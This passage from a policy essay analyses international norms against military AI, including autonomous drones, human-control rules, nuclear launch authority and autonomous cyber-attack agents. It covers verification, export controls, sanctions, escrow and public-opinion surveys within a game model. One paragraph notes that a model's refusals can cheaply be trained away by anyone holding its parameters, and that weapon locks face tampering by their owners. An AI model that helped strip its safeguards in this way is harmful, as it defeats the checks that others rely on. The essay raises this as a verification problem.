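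A rule that requires human control is harder to check than a rule against a particular function, because compliance depends partly on what the operator is thinking. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record the human decision behind an attack, and the army would deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. If someone later complained, the army would have to produce a record that matched the fingerprint, which would make it difficult to invent an approval after the attack. The scheme would not show how long the operator had thought about the target, and it would cover only weapons that the army had admitted to owning.

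Undeclared weapons are a problem for almost every such scheme. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals would have to believe that the systems they know about lack the dangerous capabilities or would refuse to use them, and that there are no hidden systems. Both are hard to establish. Anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests, so a rival would need proof about the current version as well as the original.

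Patell and Guest consider moving the restriction from software into hardware. Specialised chips could enforce agreed limits on what runs on them, though the technology may take several years to develop. They also discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that prevent their offensive use. A shield that fires only after an enemy attack would have to detect attacks correctly, and each side would have a reason to fool it. A limit on location is simpler because it depends only on the weapon's position.

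Their paper is about preventing a great-power war, but its point about location also applies to drones. The CCW's experts have already agreed that states should limit the area and duration of an autonomous attack, and a lock could enforce those limits much more easily than it could enforce good judgement. But armies routinely feed each other's drones false satellite-navigation signals, so a drone can be wrong about its location. The lock would also reassure a rival only if it covered most of the arsenal, since an army could otherwise send only its unlocked drones.

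The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorised firing, are a precedent. But they protect a government from its own officers. A lock that protects other countries from the government has to survive tampering by the weapon's owners, who have as much time as they want to take it apart.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that would verify what a weapon does but not prevent it from doing anything. Their owner could switch off the verification and break its commitment at any moment. The paper suggests that the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want verification and either can respond in kind when the other stops. Two rivals with similar forces might meet those conditions, but a newcomer facing a much weaker neighbour would not, because the neighbour has nothing to respond with.

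Compliance is easier to check for the largest AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. This could help with offensive AI, at least until someone publishes an open-weight model of similar ability a few months later. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out ways to check rules on large-scale AI, notes that small systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. Software that finds human figures in a camera image, for example, is small enough to run on a drone. The best-developed verification proposals are therefore rather poorly suited to the weapons that newcomers are most likely to build.

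Outsiders can also watch how armies use their weapons. An army that used thousands of person-hunting drones would leave wreckage and witnesses, and an officer might eventually talk. Somebody would probably accuse it within a year or two. But the relevant chance in the game is that enough governments believe the accusation to act on it, and the argument over the Kargu-2 in Libya suggests that this chance is much lower. For weapons that an army stores and never uses, it may be close to zero.

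Weak evidence also leads to false accusations, which the game has so far left out. Suppose that in each period an innocent state faces a risk q of being wrongly accused, after which every state deploys. This makes restraint less valuable, so the newcomer with d = 0.9 complies only if the detection rate p is at least 0.33 + 4q. A 5 per cent risk of false alarm raises the detection rate it needs from 0.33 to 0.53, while the incumbent's rises only from 0.11 to 0.21. Greater suspicion therefore can't make up for weak evidence, since a newcomer that expects blame whatever it does may decide to have the weapons anyway.

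### Penalties: suppliers, buyers and sanctions

A newcomer usually depends on other people's technology, so its suppliers seem the natural place to apply pressure. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Persi Paoli and colleagues report an argument for controlling the equipment that makes these chips before the chips themselves, since a country that can buy only the equipment will start making its own chips. Algorithms are much harder to control. Sweijs and Romansky mention that anyone can download YOLO, a family of programs that recognise objects in images, and that older processors can run AI on a weapon.

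The war in Ukraine supports this. Western governments have restricted sales of electronics to Russia since 2022, but Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone used a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia processor. Such parts go into so many civilian products that a determined buyer can find a middleman. Controls probably make the parts more expensive and slower to get, but that is a small penalty for a country at war.

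Suppliers have more power over specialised components. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the cameras that Türkiye used on its Bayraktar drones, and it cancelled the permits the following April after concluding that Azerbaijan had used the cameras in its war with Armenia. This penalised Türkiye, but it also led Türkiye's own industry to produce a replacement, so the drone maker could do without the supplier. Canada lifted the restrictions in January 2024 because of an unrelated bargain, in which Türkiye approved Sweden's membership of NATO.

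Controls on offensive AI can hurt people who do legitimate security work. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list. Persi Paoli and colleagues recount that the wording was so broad that it threatened both legitimate tools for testing a network's defences and international cooperation among security researchers. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers can act more precisely by closing one customer's account.

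A company's customers usually have more power over it than its suppliers do. A defence ministry can require that a drone record each human approval, or that nobody can remove the approval step without the manufacturer's help. A start-up that wants the contract will comply from the start, even if it has never heard of a norm. But procurement can also work against restraint, as the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" did, so this pressure restrains companies only as much as the buyer wants it to.

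Stigma can affect suppliers even in countries that reject a ban. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop making them, citing a lack of orders and the political climate, although the United States had never joined the treaty against them. Disapproval had helped to end production, but the American government still sent Ukraine cluster shells from its old stocks in 2023. Stigma would have less effect on a drone company, which can market the same product to farmers as a flying camera.

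Sanctions against a whole state can be much larger, but governments have to agree to impose them each time, and some will have reasons not to. Patell and Guest discuss penalties that take effect automatically. Their main precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, if any party complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the next month. Russia and China said the move was invalid. Automatic penalties therefore remove the need to pass a new resolution, but they don't ensure that every government will enforce the sanctions.

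Automatic penalties would also need a formal agreement and a reliable trigger. The harsher the penalty, the more certain a state will want to be that a rival can't trigger it with forged evidence. Few governments would accept a severe automatic penalty for a breach as hard to prove as a software change.

Patell and Guest also suggest escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that a state forfeits if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. They regard this as speculative, and a great power would be very reluctant to agree. It would be less of a change for the many smaller countries that already rent computing power abroad. The threat would be serious for a government that ran cyber operations on rented computers, but not for one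 whose drones carry all the computing they need.

Sanctions raise a further difficulty in the game. If they end as soon as a cheat gives up its weapons, a state can deploy the weapons, enjoy the advantage until somebody notices, then disarm and go back to receiving R, having lost nothing. Permanent sanctions deter better, but a state already under them has no reason to disarm. Governments usually choose sanctions they can lift, because they want the offender to change its behaviour. Sanctions with a fixed minimum period would keep some of the deterrent and still give the offender a reason to disarm.

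Public condemnation is the easiest penalty to impose for breaking an informal norm, and often the only one available. Patell and Guest analyse it as an "audience cost", the damage a government suffers for breaking its word in front of voters or other states. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign audiences matter more if the state needs something from them. India's concern for its reputation during the Kashmir crises fits this, since it wanted to be counted among the responsible powers.

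Some newcomers don't want such a place. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has kept its nuclear weapons. Condemnation can even be useful to an armed group. Islamic State published films of its murders, partly to terrify its enemies and partly to attract recruits. A group like that might advertise a drone that hunts people. In the game's terms, stigma would then add to T instead of to S, because the weapon would be more useful to the group the more it horrified other people.

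Expensive gestures are also a poor guide to which newcomers can be trusted. Patell and Guest show that if a gesture costs a state the same whatever it does later, an aggressive state will make it too, because it gains even more than a peaceful one from lulling its rivals. Hosting a summit on responsible AI, for example, is just as expensive if the host is secretly building the weapons. A promise is more believable if the state loses something only by breaking it, as with escrow.

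### Would the public object?

A government might also comply because its own citizens would object if it didn't. In December 2018, Ipsos polled people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found that 61 per cent opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The poll asked about such weapons in the abstract, though, so it can't show what people would think in a war.

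*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides more recent and more detailed figures. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human intervention.

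The fully autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). In the other eight countries, the average response was neutral or slightly accepting. Opposition was much stronger in 2018, when 61 per cent were opposed. Opinion may have shifted during the war in Ukraine, but the questions also differed. The 2026 question described a defensive system on a battlefield, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met stronger moral opposition.

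The survey also asked whether people thought it morally wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions. Their answers had almost no relation to their average support for the six uses. The answers helped predict opposition to the fully autonomous system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17, but a general belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor, at 0.74. People who considered AI dangerous were slightly more likely to support its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may expect rivals to build it anyway. The survey could not test this because it questioned each person only once and did not vary what the enemy was doing.

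Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, so people within a country differed far more from one another than the average Finn did from the average Chinese respondent. This may suggest that newcomers' citizens would hold similar views, though the survey left out India, Türkiye, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, where opinion matters more for the spread of these weapons than it does in surveyed countries such as Spain.

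Experiments give a better idea of whether opposition would last, because researchers can tell different groups different things about the same weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told some Americans that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives and others that they weren't. He also varied whether the weapons were said to protect American troops. Opposition was weaker when the weapons were described as more useful. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter objected that he had led people to think only about costs and benefits. In her view, he had measured when people set aside their moral concerns, not what those concerns were.

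Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had left out a version of his experiment in which the weapons worked worse because earlier research had already shown public opposition. Carpenter has the better argument about public conscience, which is the question under the Martens Clause. Horowitz's experiment is more relevant to predicting whether voters would restrain a government, because a government that wants the weapons will talk about saving soldiers' lives, and voters will hear that argument along with the moral one.

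Later studies suggest that accuracy matters a great deal to public opinion. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than systems with human operators. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed people's views in much the same way in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

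Some opposition is probably firmer than this. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two American surveys to separate people who object to the weapons themselves from people who object to their likely results. It found that moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A manufacturer with good test results could therefore win over some opponents, but not all.

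There is less evidence on what happens when the enemy already has the weapon. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a student newspaper's report of a talk, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. In *Adopting AI* (2023), a study of American attitudes, the average support score rose from 2.03 for autonomous weapons in general to 2.31 for a situation of high importance to national security. The increase is modest, and a situation can be important to national security without the enemy having autonomous weapons. Opposition does seem to weaken under threat, though "go away" may be too strong.

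Public opinion is therefore a weak restraint in the cases where compliance in the game depends on a strong one. Voters can't object to a secret deployment. If its discovery leads everyone to deploy, the government can point to armed enemies, and many voters will accept that. Domestic opposition is more useful if other countries respond with targeted penalties and still don't deploy, because the government would then have to explain why it needs a weapon that its neighbours don't have. Even then, opposition would matter only if the government had to care what voters think, and many possible newcomers wouldn't have to care very much.

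### Adoptable, verifiable, enforceable

Sweijs and Romansky name three conditions that help a norm spread and take root. The norm should be adoptable, meaning that the key actors can accept it given their interests and values. It should be verifiable, so that others can establish whether a state complies, through formal inspections or less formal monitoring. And it should be enforceable, meaning that others can act to bring about compliance. These conditions correspond closely to the terms of the game. A small gap between T and R makes a norm easier to adopt, verification raises p, and enforcement raises S.

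Sweijs and Romansky add that a state's decision to adopt a norm depends on who else has adopted it and whether those states are friends or likely enemies. This affects the newcomer's R, since mutual restraint is worth little to a state if the neighbour it fears doesn't take part. The four candidate prohibitions differ considerably in how well they meet the three conditions.

| Prohibition on | Adoptable? | Verifiable? | Enforceable against a newcomer? |
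| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Partly: the public likes this use least, but major producers resist a ban | Poorly before use, and only sometimes afterwards | Partly, through buyers and makers of special components |
| Any weapon used without human control | Easily if "control" stays vague, hardly if it is strict | Very poorly, though records of approvals would help | Mainly through procurement rules |
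| AI authority over nuclear launch | Yes for several nuclear states, since they give up little | Very poorly from outside | Hardly, because a new nuclear state has already withstood heavy pressure |
| AI agents that attack computer systems on their own | Yes for most companies, doubtful for intelligence agencies | The damage often, its author less often | Against companies, through criminal law and loss of access; much less against states |

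Changing a norm to better meet one condition can make another harder to meet. Governments readily endorse human control as long as each can decide what it means. Sealed records of every attack would make compliance easier to verify, but fewer armies would agree to keep them for fear of revealing their tactics. Harsh automatic sanctions would make a norm easier to enforce but discourage the states most likely to face them from joining.

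A newcomer's first purchase is probably the best time to ask for such concessions. A country that has no drones of its own may accept locks and record-keeping as conditions of the sale, but that depends on what other sellers offer. If Israel insists on an approval step that nobody can remove and Türkiye or China offers a similar drone without one, the customer can buy that drone instead.
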